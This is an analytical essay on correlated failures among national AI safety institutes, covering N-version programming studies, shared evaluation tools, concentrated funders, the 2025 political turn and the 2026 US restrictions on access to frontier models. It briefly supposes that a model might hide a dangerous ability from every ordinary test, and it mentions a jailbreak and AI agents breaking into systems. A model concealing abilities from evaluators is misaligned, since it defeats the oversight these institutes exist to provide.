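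Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 student programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

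About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, several students forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the middle one can be listed second or at either end. Others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. Every shared fault they found in their preliminary analysis occurred at both universities, so distance didn't help.

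Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that the programs were casual classroom work on a small problem, with too little testing. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They cited a UCLA study in which testers removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

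In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can cause failures on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, with Kelly among the researchers, which again found that failures were not independent.

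Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on the narrow question of independence. Their critics conjectured that a stricter process would make failures independent, but nobody had tested this in a controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson were also careful not to overgeneralize from one small program, and they did not conclude that N-version programming is useless.

Their figures support that caution. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a majority vote among three failed on about 40. Voting made failures roughly 17 times rarer, but if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input per million.

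*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, and about two-thirds of the possible trios never failed.

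Changing the programming language added little protection. Shape of Code found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed. For each language, at least two programs written in that language failed on between 424 and 426 of those inputs. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

### When institutes share testing software

The institutes that share Inspect and the network's joint guidance on testing run two different risks.

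The smaller one is a loss of capacity. Inspect is open source, so this shared dependency would fail slowly, leaving time to find a substitute.

The larger risk is that several institutes make the same mistake while all of them are open and fully funded. If two institutes each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability in a new model, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If half of the misses come from a flaw in shared software or the agreed method, the beta-factor formula gives 0.05 + 0.05², or about 5%. The second test then halves the risk of a miss instead of cutting it by a factor of ten. Readers of two matching reports therefore need to know how much of the testing was separate.

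Writing a second piece of testing software would reduce this risk, but Knight and Leveson's results suggest it would help less than one might hope. Their programmers worked separately and still made errors at the same difficult points. Two institutes that write their own code could both miss a dangerous ability because neither thought to look for it, or because the model hides it from every ordinary test. They would gain more from using different methods, for example by having one institute run automated tests while the other has human experts test the model.

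Using different methods would make the institutes' results harder to compare, which is the problem the joint guidance tries to solve. The smaller institutes also lack the resources to write everything themselves. A reasonable compromise is to share software for routine tests and keep separate methods for the few results that would change a government's decision.

### Funders as a shared dependency

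National institutes are publicly funded, so one foundation's bankruptcy would not close them. Nonprofit evaluators and research groups are more exposed. Coefficient Giving, which supports many of them, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In a 2023 funding overview, Stephen McAleese estimated that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, spent about $46m on AI safety that year and was probably the world's largest funder in the field. That is about half of what the British government budgeted for AISI two years later.

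Counting funders can understate this concentration. If one funder supplied 60% of the money and ten others supplied 4% each, the eleven would be equivalent to only 2.7 equal-sized funders under the effective-number formula, even if they were independent.

The beta-factor model shows how a shared dependency limits the protection gained by spreading institutions across countries. Suppose five research groups in five countries each get most of their income from the same funder, which has a 5% chance of collapsing within a decade. The chance of losing all five groups is then at least 5%, about 350 times what it would be if the losses were independent. Moving a group to a sixth country would not change the risk from the shared funder.

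The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, came close to this example. FTX's charitable arm opened the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on long-term risks, including those from AI. By September the fund had committed more than $160m. On 10 November its whole staff resigned and said it would be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Grantees in different countries lost promised money in the same week, although nothing had changed in their own countries' politics.

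The losses also reached money that grantees had already received. FTX's bankruptcy estate tried to recover past donations to repay the exchange's customers and other creditors. Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States, agreed to pay back about $26.8m, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. So a grantee that had saved its FTX grants as a reserve could have lost that too.

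The damage spread to groups that had never taken money from FTX, a case of contagion that followed from a shared dependency. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the area that included AI safety while it worked out how to respond, and said it would have to be more selective. With one large funder gone, more applicants were competing for the remaining money.

Both funders' fortunes also depended on technology investments, so both became poorer in 2022 even though their fortunes were separate and separately managed. Moskovitz held much of his wealth in shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and those shares lost almost two-thirds of their value that year. Bitcoin fell by about the same proportion. FTX failed directly because it misused customers' money, but falling cryptocurrency prices helped to expose the misuse.

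A research group that wants protection therefore has to consider where its funders' money comes from as well as how many funders it has. A government agency, a foundation with an old and widely invested endowment, and a technology billionaire are less likely to run short of money at the same time than three technology billionaires. Few groups can choose their funders this freely, and public money carries the political risk that private grants avoid. Funders can do more, for example by paying for a year or more of work in advance, which gives a grantee time to look for another source.

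## The 2025 shift away from AI safety as a test of joint loss

The politics of AI changed in Washington in January 2025, and within months governments elsewhere were also talking less about danger and more about growth. This is the nearest thing so far to a test of whether AI safety institutes in different countries fall together. The test is imperfect because every country with an institute felt the change, whereas a natural experiment would include unaffected countries for comparison. But the institutes already existed when the change began, and nearly two years of results were available by the end of November 2026.

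### Signs of a joint turn

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, collected evidence that many governments had moved in the same direction. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Canada in June 2025 and issued a statement on AI and prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". It mainly covers the risks of straining power grids and leaving people behind. Two years earlier, the same group had written a code of conduct that asked developers to test their models for biological threats.

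The Paris AI summit in February 2025 differed from the earlier ones in Britain and Seoul, which had concentrated on safety. The American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although it had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. Months later the United States renamed its own institute and told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

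Legislation also shifted away from AI safety. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the EU's AI Act. Japan passed a law to promote AI research and use, and some commentators described South Korea's new law as far friendlier to innovation than the EU's. Britain kept delaying its AI bill.

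This long list contains fewer separate observations than it seems to. The G7 statement needed the agreement of all seven governments, so the absence of a word from it can reflect the objection of a single member. The Paris summit shows disagreement as well as a change of tone, because dozens of governments, including France's, signed the statement that America and Britain rejected. Decisions that governments made separately are better evidence, though the ones listed here concern quite different things, such as the name of an institute and the law on liability.

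Kraus was also arguing a case and chose examples to illustrate it. He listed exceptions, including new AI laws in California, Texas and Utah, an agreement between the British and Canadian institutes, and joint testing by several institutes, but judged that such efforts were becoming rarer.

### The institutes before and after

In the table, the entry before each arrow is what an institute had at the end of 2024, and the entry after it is the latest information up to November 2026. A dash marks a missing value, though the government may well have published it.

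| Institute | Exists | Budget | Staff | Mandate | Model access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Yes → yes, renamed | — → £60m a year planned, plus £120m | — → 200 or more (2025) | Safety, including bias → security, without bias | Voluntary tests → voluntary tests |
| United States | Yes → yes, renamed twice | $10m → $10m a year, plus a loan | — → under 70 (estimate) | Safety tests and standards → innovation, security, competition with China | OpenAI, Anthropic → new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
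| European Union | Yes → yes | — | — | Regulation → regulation | — |
| Japan | Yes → yes | — → ¥380m (2025) | — → 31 (2025), with a plan to double | — → evaluation and guidance | — |
| Canada | Yes → yes | — | — | — → evaluation and standards | — |
| France | Network member → yes | — | — | — | — |
| Australia | Network member, no institute → yes | None → A$29.9m over four years | None → — | None → tracking and evaluating advanced AI | None → — |
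| Germany | No → founding decision, June 2026 | None → — | None → — | None → undecided | None → — |
| Singapore, South Korea, Kenya | Network members → on a 2026 list of institutes | — | — | — | — |

The staff column has no figure for any working institute at the end of 2024, so it can't show whether staffing rose or fell. Britain's 2024 budget is also missing, because the £100m the government announced in 2023 for the body that became AISI was a starting sum, not a yearly budget. The American figure for 2024 comes from EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial reference page, and is weaker evidence than the British, Japanese and Australian figures, which come from governments. The model access column is almost empty outside Britain and the United States.

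The existence column is nearly complete. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) listed institutes in all ten jurisdictions in the network in late 2024, and added India. On that evidence, no government closed its institute after the 2025 shift. The list is weak evidence for the smallest members, though. Australia joined the network before it had an institute, so Kenya's place on the list doesn't prove that anyone there is testing models.

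### The American record

The American center came closest to a loss, but its testing continued and in some ways grew. In 2024 it had formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). These let government staff test models before and after release, sometimes in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards, or none, so that testers can see what the models can do. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations.

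The center's leadership was much less stable. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall, who replaced Collin Burns as director, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director. The White House had gained more control in the meantime. Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that in about April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited two White House officials, science policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. The three senior staff due to move to the White House in October would report to them.

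The public lost the most. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the new testing agreements, as Transformer reported, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. By August members of Congress were asking why, according to ABC News. Earlier in the spring, NIST had announced the center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. After the center's second renaming, the NIST website still carried the center's new guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI, so the restriction seems to apply to results about particular models, not to general advice.

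In the same month that the administration blocked the reports, other parts of the government were trying to strengthen the center. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced the bill that would write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress continued to provide about $10m a year, which suggests that the center lost its public voice but kept its budget.

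The center is best described as impaired. A foreign government that had planned to rely on its published assessments would have received none after June.

### Growth in other countries

While Washington was restricting its center, several other governments expanded theirs. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) linked the other countries' interest to AISI's tests of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could exploit computer security weaknesses. Kendall said the plan should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States.

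Australia's institute opened after the 2025 shift and still has "safety" in its name. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum with AISI to share information about advanced models, work on testing methods and possibly exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to found an institute called DE-AISI. Wählisch reported that the idea drew wider attention during a public debate about whether criminals could use Mythos to attack German banks. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were competing to host the institute, and the government had not settled what the institute should do. The digital industry association Bitkom wants it to study only threats from the most advanced models and to stay out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research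 Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also cover privacy, ethics, and the use of AI in jobs, healthcare and policing.

In October Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 agreement between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists joint work on standards, regular exchanges about new risks, and possible coordinated tests. The two countries will share sensitive material through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had signed an international call for control of advanced AI models in September.

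Britain increased its funding the most. The £120m for AISI in October was part of a package of more than £415m for AI security, according to the trade association techUK's *Budget Bytes*. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Burnham had taken office in July, so AISI's funding grew despite a change of prime minister, though this was a mild political test because the same party stayed in power.

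Some of this growth is still only planned. Germany has made its decision but has not settled the mandate, and the agreement Burnham hopes for at the G20 is a year away. Most of the new partnerships also run through London. They spread knowledge to more countries but would help less if a British government turned against the work.

### American influence or a shared mood

Kraus considered the change of administration in Washington a major cause of the shift. American companies lead in AI, and the administration used economic pressure. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order outlining plans for tariffs and other measures against foreign rules that harm American technology companies. His administration also lobbied against the EU's AI Act. Kraus suggested that leaders who wanted to calm relations with Washington might avoid AI policies that diverge from its priorities.

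The shift would be contagion if other governments changed course because America had. If Washington threatened each government directly, it would be closer to a common shock, and a country's exposure would depend on how much it trades with the United States. A minister who wanted to protect an institute would need to know which it was, because reassuring colleagues that they need not follow America's example wouldn't help against a tariff.

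Kraus also named competition with China, lobbying by companies, and the growing commercial success of AI as causes, none of which depend on Trump. These are common factors, and France is the best evidence for them. It had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. About 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for such models and argued that companies should regulate themselves. Joe Biden was still president, and his administration was promoting international cooperation on AI risks.

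The French turn has a plausible local explanation. The French start-up Mistral raised €105m in June 2023, and Cédric O, a co-founder and former digital affairs minister, warned that heavy compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Several countries had promising AI companies to protect, so similar pressures could produce similar decisions without any government copying another. However, France's case concerns regulation rather than institutes, and France joined the institutes' network a year after opposing the rules.

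The events of early 2025 came too close together for their timing to separate these explanations. Trump took office in January, the same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The release set off record losses in the shares of the American chipmaker Nvidia and made the race with China look closer. The Paris summit followed in February. A government that changed its tone that spring could have been reacting to any or all of these.

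Britain renamed its institute about four months before the United States did, so it was not copying an American decision about institutes. It may still have been responding to Vance's speech or trying to please the new administration.

The White House's treatment of the center in 2026 offers a better test of contagion. If trouble at one institute tends to spread, other governments should have become more likely to cut their own institutes. Australia, Germany, Canada and Britain did the opposite. This is evidence against strong contagion in capacity, but it covers only a few months, and governments may take longer to follow an example.

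A different common factor was also pushing funding up. Mythos features in both the British and the German accounts, which suggests that alarming new abilities persuaded several governments at once that they needed testers. That could have hidden some weaker contagion from the United States. It also means that funding in these countries rose together in 2026 for a shared reason, and could fall together if the alarm faded.

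Lobbying seems a smaller threat to the institutes than to regulation. TechUK, whose members include large technology companies, had asked for more AISI funding and welcomed the result. OpenAI asked American policymakers to give their center more money and support, according to ABC News. Bitkom wants a German institute that researches but does not regulate. Companies may accept bodies that test models as long as they can't give orders. If so, lobbying could explain why governments weakened or delayed laws in 2025 without closing any institutes, and why most institutes still have little legal authority. Three examples can't settle this, and companies may support the institutes publicly while resisting particular tests.

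Public opinion explains less of the shift. Kraus cited Ipsos surveys in which the share of people optimistic about AI products rose by 10 points in France and Germany between 2022 and 2024, but by only 4 in the United States, where the political change was sharpest. By November 2026, Americans did not seem enthusiastic about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and House members from both parties launched a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

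The 2025 shift may also have been a return to an older pattern. Kraus's history of G7 statements shows that from 2016 to 2018 they mostly stressed AI's benefits, with some mention of risks. The strong concern of 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT. On this reading, the cautious years were unusual, and governments returned to their usual priorities once they were no longer surprised by ChatGPT.

American influence probably explains much of the vocabulary and timing of the 2025 shift, while commercial competition better explains the resistance to regulation that began earlier. Neither appears to have reduced capacity outside the United States.

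### Security as a legitimate priority

Some people wouldn't call any of this a retreat. Elected governments are entitled to choose which risks their institutes study, and cyber attacks and biological weapons were already among the most serious. An institute with about 200 staff can't study everything, and by leaving bias and freedom of speech to others, AISI could put more people on dangers that few other bodies are equipped to test.

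A narrower mandate may also last longer. Kraus noted that some American Republicans see "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. When the Commerce Department renamed its institute, it complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*). An institute that avoids those disputes gives a hostile party fewer reasons to close it. In the factor model, it has less exposure to partisan politics.

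Kraus granted that the shift could bring useful products sooner, help democracies compete better with China, and allow for later rules that might suit the technology better than early ones. He still thought governments would be unprepared if serious dangers appeared quickly.

The British record supports the objection. On its website, the AI Security Institute still describes its goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial". In November 2026 it wrote to Prime Minister Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute raised loss of control, a central worry of people who work on AI safety, even though its name does not include "safety".

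The objection works less well for the United States. The priorities that NIST (2026) listed for the center in March cover the spread of AI through the economy, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. A government could reasonably choose all of these, but a change of priorities doesn't explain why it would stop the center from publishing finished assessments. The administration may be justified in keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of a model's hacking capabilities could help attackers. It would have a stronger case if it published the rest, as the center did with its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring.

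The British change also left people who worried mainly about discrimination or misinformation with one fewer public body examining AI on their behalf. Whether that counts as a loss of safety work depends on how broadly one defines safety, and supporters and critics of the narrower focus define it differently.

### Wording, mandate and capacity

The three moved together to very different degrees, official language most of all. Within about six months in 2025, governments in North America, Europe and Asia were emphasising opportunity over risk, and no comparable group was moving the other way. Official language was also the quickest to reverse. Burnham's promise to put "AI safety" at the top of the G20's agenda came about 17 months after the G7 left the term out.

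Names are an even less reliable guide to what an institute does. Only the British and American members of the network dropped "safety" from their names, though the network later dropped it too. The second American renaming probably had little to do with the center's work. It followed a late September order in which the president told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

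Mandates changed in only partly similar ways. Britain and the United States both turned towards security in the first half of 2025, but Britain removed some subjects from its institute's mandate, while the United States also gave its center a commercial and diplomatic role. The other rows of the table show no clear change, although several of their cells are empty.

Capacity barely fell anywhere, as far as the available figures show. The American budget stayed flat, and Australia went from having no institute to having a funded one. Britain's government planned a 9% cut but then promised an increase. By this measure the 2025 shift produced no joint loss, and anyone who judged the danger from summit statements would have greatly overestimated it.

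That observer might have been right to worry if the mood had lasted longer. Budgets usually follow politics with a delay, and Britain set the lower figure of £60m a year in 2025, when political talk of AI's opportunities was at its strongest. The mood changed again before the next round of spending decisions. No government had to decide whether to keep funding its institute during a severe budget crisis, and no institute outside the United States faced leaders openly hostile to its work, so the shock they survived was fairly mild.

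## The 2026 interruptions in access to American AI models

In 2026, while other governments increased funding for their AI safety institutes, the US government twice restricted who could use the newest American models. In June it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of them. In September, according to press reports, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from Britain's AISI. Both restrictions ended. AISI kept its staff and budget throughout, but US officials had shown that they could stop part of its work.

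### The June order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that let federal agencies check the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before public release. Companies could choose whether to take part. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the order lets the American government preview the systems before any other "trusted partner".

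A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of the more advanced Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use. On 10 June a well-known figure on X claimed to have found a jailbreak for Fable, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from producing dangerous material. On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

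Export controls normally apply to goods such as computer chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reported that the order was, by several accounts, the first export control to target particular AI models. Anthropic had no practical way to sort the customers of its shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

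The Commerce Department gave no public explanation at first. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), though it understood that the jailbreak was the reason. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

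Access returned in stages over several weeks. Lutnick first let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, according to a letter quoted on the forum Hacker News, a weak source for the details. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, then negotiated an end to the controls, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Advisers Meet With Anthropic Executive Over AI Safety*.

The order came too late to do AISI much harm. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had used Mythos and Fable to identify risks before the models were released (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If Lutnick had sent his letter two weeks earlier, it could have ended those tests.

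### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

On 1 September Anthropic gave a new version of its model, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners in Project Glasswing, who use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software. AISI did not get to test it first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relied on the Financial Times, says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and that similar American organisations did get access.

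Nobody has established why Anthropic denied Britain access to the new model. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the same reporting, some British officials suspected that the US had requested it but had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment. A week earlier, it had said it was working with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad.

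AISI still had access to OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI had tested it before its public release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations, according to Minval Politika, so Britain was not the only country without it.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. According to a Reuters summary carried by CNA, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) added that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6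 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Much of the coverage repeated Politico's report, but the request is fairly well established because a British official separately confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. The request's effect on AISI is much less clear. The British government said that AISI was still working closely with both companies, and did not confirm that the institute had lost access to any model. Ministers probably would not have announced a loss anyway. When asked in January which companies had shared models before release, Narayan (2026) replied for the government in *Artificial Intelligence* that it gives no running commentary on the models being tested.

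The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position and that the companies could again share models with AISI early. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but the true length could be different. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it, and 40 days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the Telegraph's story. The Telegraph also reported only that the companies were allowed to share models, and they could have taken longer to start doing so.

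### How Washington could stop work in London

AISI tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only new legislation could give it a right to do so. The developers it most needs are American companies with strong reasons to stay on good terms with their own government. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after a dispute about military use of its models, and the company was still suing over it in September. An informal request from the White House can therefore strongly influence these companies even without legal force. Once they comply, British testers have nothing to test, regardless of their number or their prime minister's support.

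The developers are a shared dependency and their government is a common factor. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Washington cuts off foreign testers for good during the decade, and that each of the five invented institutes, all outside America, also has its own 17% chance of being lost for local reasons. A single institute would have a 34% chance of being unable to test new American models by the end of the decade (1 − 0.8 × 0.83). With five institutes, the chance that none could test them would be 20.01%, because spreading removes nearly all of the local risk but none of the risk from Washington.

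An order against foreigners would not apply to an American institute. If one of the five were American and its own 17% risk were unrelated to the ban, the chance that no institute could test the models would fall to 3.4%. But a government that shuts out foreign testers may also interfere with its own. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreigners from Anthropic's models and also stopped the American center from publishing its reports on models. If both policies had lasted, the only testers with access would have been unable to publish.

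### Which institutes had something to lose

The terms of the June order applied equally to every institute outside America. They also covered foreign researchers at American nonprofits and companies, so some staff at a group based in California could have lost access. The September request, as reported, concerned only British testers.

The institute with the most early access to models had the most to lose from a ban on sharing them early, while an institute without such access would lose nothing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in July that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. This means that no other institute outside America could have taken over AISI's tests of Mythos 5.1. Citing Politico, CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* reported that discussions of Mythos had largely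 left out the EU, and that it was unclear whether the EU's AI Office had access.

The September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and nothing in the reports suggests that this cooperation stopped. But DeepMind's parent company is American, so a formal order could probably cover its models too.

### Work that needs no special access

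The table shows how the two restrictions affected different kinds of work, going by the terms that officials and journalists described.

| Work | What testers need | June order | September request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before release | The developer's agreement | AISI had already finished | On hold until the US review |
| Testing restricted models | The developer's approval | Impossible for Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 already withheld, reason unconfirmed |
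| Testing publicly released models | A customer account | Impossible for Fable 5 | Unaffected |
| Testing open-weight models | A downloaded copy | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Research on methods and standards | Staff and computers | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Open-weight models are the safest to rely on, because anyone can download them and governments cannot easily take back the copies. An institute in Tokyo or Ottawa can run them on its own computers without permission. But the strongest American models are closed, and a study of an open model can miss dangers that appear first in a more capable one.

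Public release usually gives testers access to a model, but Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its launch. Testing after release is also too late to fix weaknesses before criminals can look for them. Public versions normally have safeguards on, which makes it harder to measure what the model could do without them. Some models are never released publicly. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, noted that outsiders could not verify Anthropic's claims about Mythos because the company had not made it publicly available.

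Research on testing methods depends much less on the developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommended that AISI do more of it, for example on ways to verify claims about AI systems, or to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They also wanted AISI to help British testing companies become trusted providers, which would require ministers to widen its mandate. They warned against spreading its technical staff too thin. This work would not replace early testing, through which AISI found dozens of weaknesses in models before their release.

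Even this research has some American backing. AISI's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend, and its supporters include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canada's institute and several charities (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The fund could continue without the two companies, though it might be smaller.

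### Would a legal right of access have held?

The British government has so far chosen not to give AISI legal powers over developers. When asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to do so, Clark (2025), then a technology minister, answered in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The position had softened a little by September 2026, when Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business and trade committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

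The American center's access is also voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their agreements with it to match the administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. These agreements are harder for a company to abandon than Britain's because the American government can punish the company in other ways, while Britain has much less power to do so.

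The EU has gone furthest in law. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The Act's timetable allows the Commission to enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, about seven weeks after the June order.

These powers would probably not have helped in June even if they had been in force. Anthropic would have had to choose between breaking an American order and paying a European fine, and it had already withdrawn the product. The Commission responded as any other foreign government might, saying that security was a shared concern and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

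The Act may not apply to Mythos 5.1, because it covers models on the EU market and Anthropic had offered this one only to vetted American organisations. CMS, writing about the original Mythos, thought the company could probably rely on an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on sale. It was less sure whether the Act would cover a model that was unavailable to Europeans but was used to hack software in Europe.

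The Act might have helped with Opus 5.5 or the two new GPT-6 models once the companies put them on sale in Europe, but it would not have guaranteed a test beforehand. A British law requiring testing before sale would go further, and it would give companies a reason to refuse an informal request from Washington, since complying would mean losing British customers. The law could not force them to defy a formal American order, and a company might launch in Britain later. Legal access would therefore have offered some protection in September but very little in June.

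### A quick recovery or a warning

The events can reasonably be seen as a sign of resilience. Each restriction ended within weeks, AISI tested Astra in between, and AISI's budget grew in October. The September request was also understandable, since the Americans wanted to be sure that models were secure before sharing them. AI agents had been breaking into real computer systems, including an Australian government health portal. The versions that testers receive often have weaker safeguards, so they would be especially dangerous if they leaked.

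A senior official also told Politico that American agencies' policy was to review every new frontier model from American companies first. That matches the June executive order. It is also compatible with the Astra tests if American agencies finished early enough to leave AISI some time. But if a review takes the full month, foreign testers have no time to test the model before release unless the company delays the launch. The policy could therefore end early testing abroad even if no one decides to end it.

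A short interruption can also do lasting damage because new models appear so often. Of the five September launches named above, AISI tested Astra in advance but, according to press reports, did not test Mythos 5.1. It is uncertain whether AISI tested the other three in advance. An institute that regains access can still study a model that went on sale in the meantime, but it can no longer report weaknesses before customers start using it.

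The next interruption may last longer if it resembles the September request. In June Anthropic lost every customer for its two best models, so it had a strong reason to negotiate. A developer that withholds a model from one foreign institute loses only some valuable free testing by experts, which an American center can also provide. AISI's best protection may be to find things that other testers miss, so that companies and American officials want it involved.

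For anyone planning ahead, it is more useful to read the interruptions as a warning. The quick reversal shows that the Trump administration was willing to change its mind in October, but it gives Britain no assurance for a time when relations are worse, for instance during a trade dispute. The events also showed that restricting access takes little effort. Lutnick needed one letter in June, and the White House apparently needed only a request in September.

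British politicians and researchers have drawn similar conclusions. Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan* reported the AI minister's call for more investment in British technology, data centres and companies. According to the University of Oxford, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme there, said that Parliament should ask whether the country has "reliable, sovereign access" to the most advanced AI. The government is putting £1.6bn into British AI companies and hardware, which could make the economy less dependent on American suppliers. But AISI would still need an American developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and the developer might still need the US government's consent.

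On 30 November Andy Burnham called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks, and asked AI companies to work with AISI (Prime Minister's Office). American support for binding rules looked doubtful, since Trump had dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme" when Burnham proposed global AI standards in September.

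## Estimating joint risk from few institutions and few years

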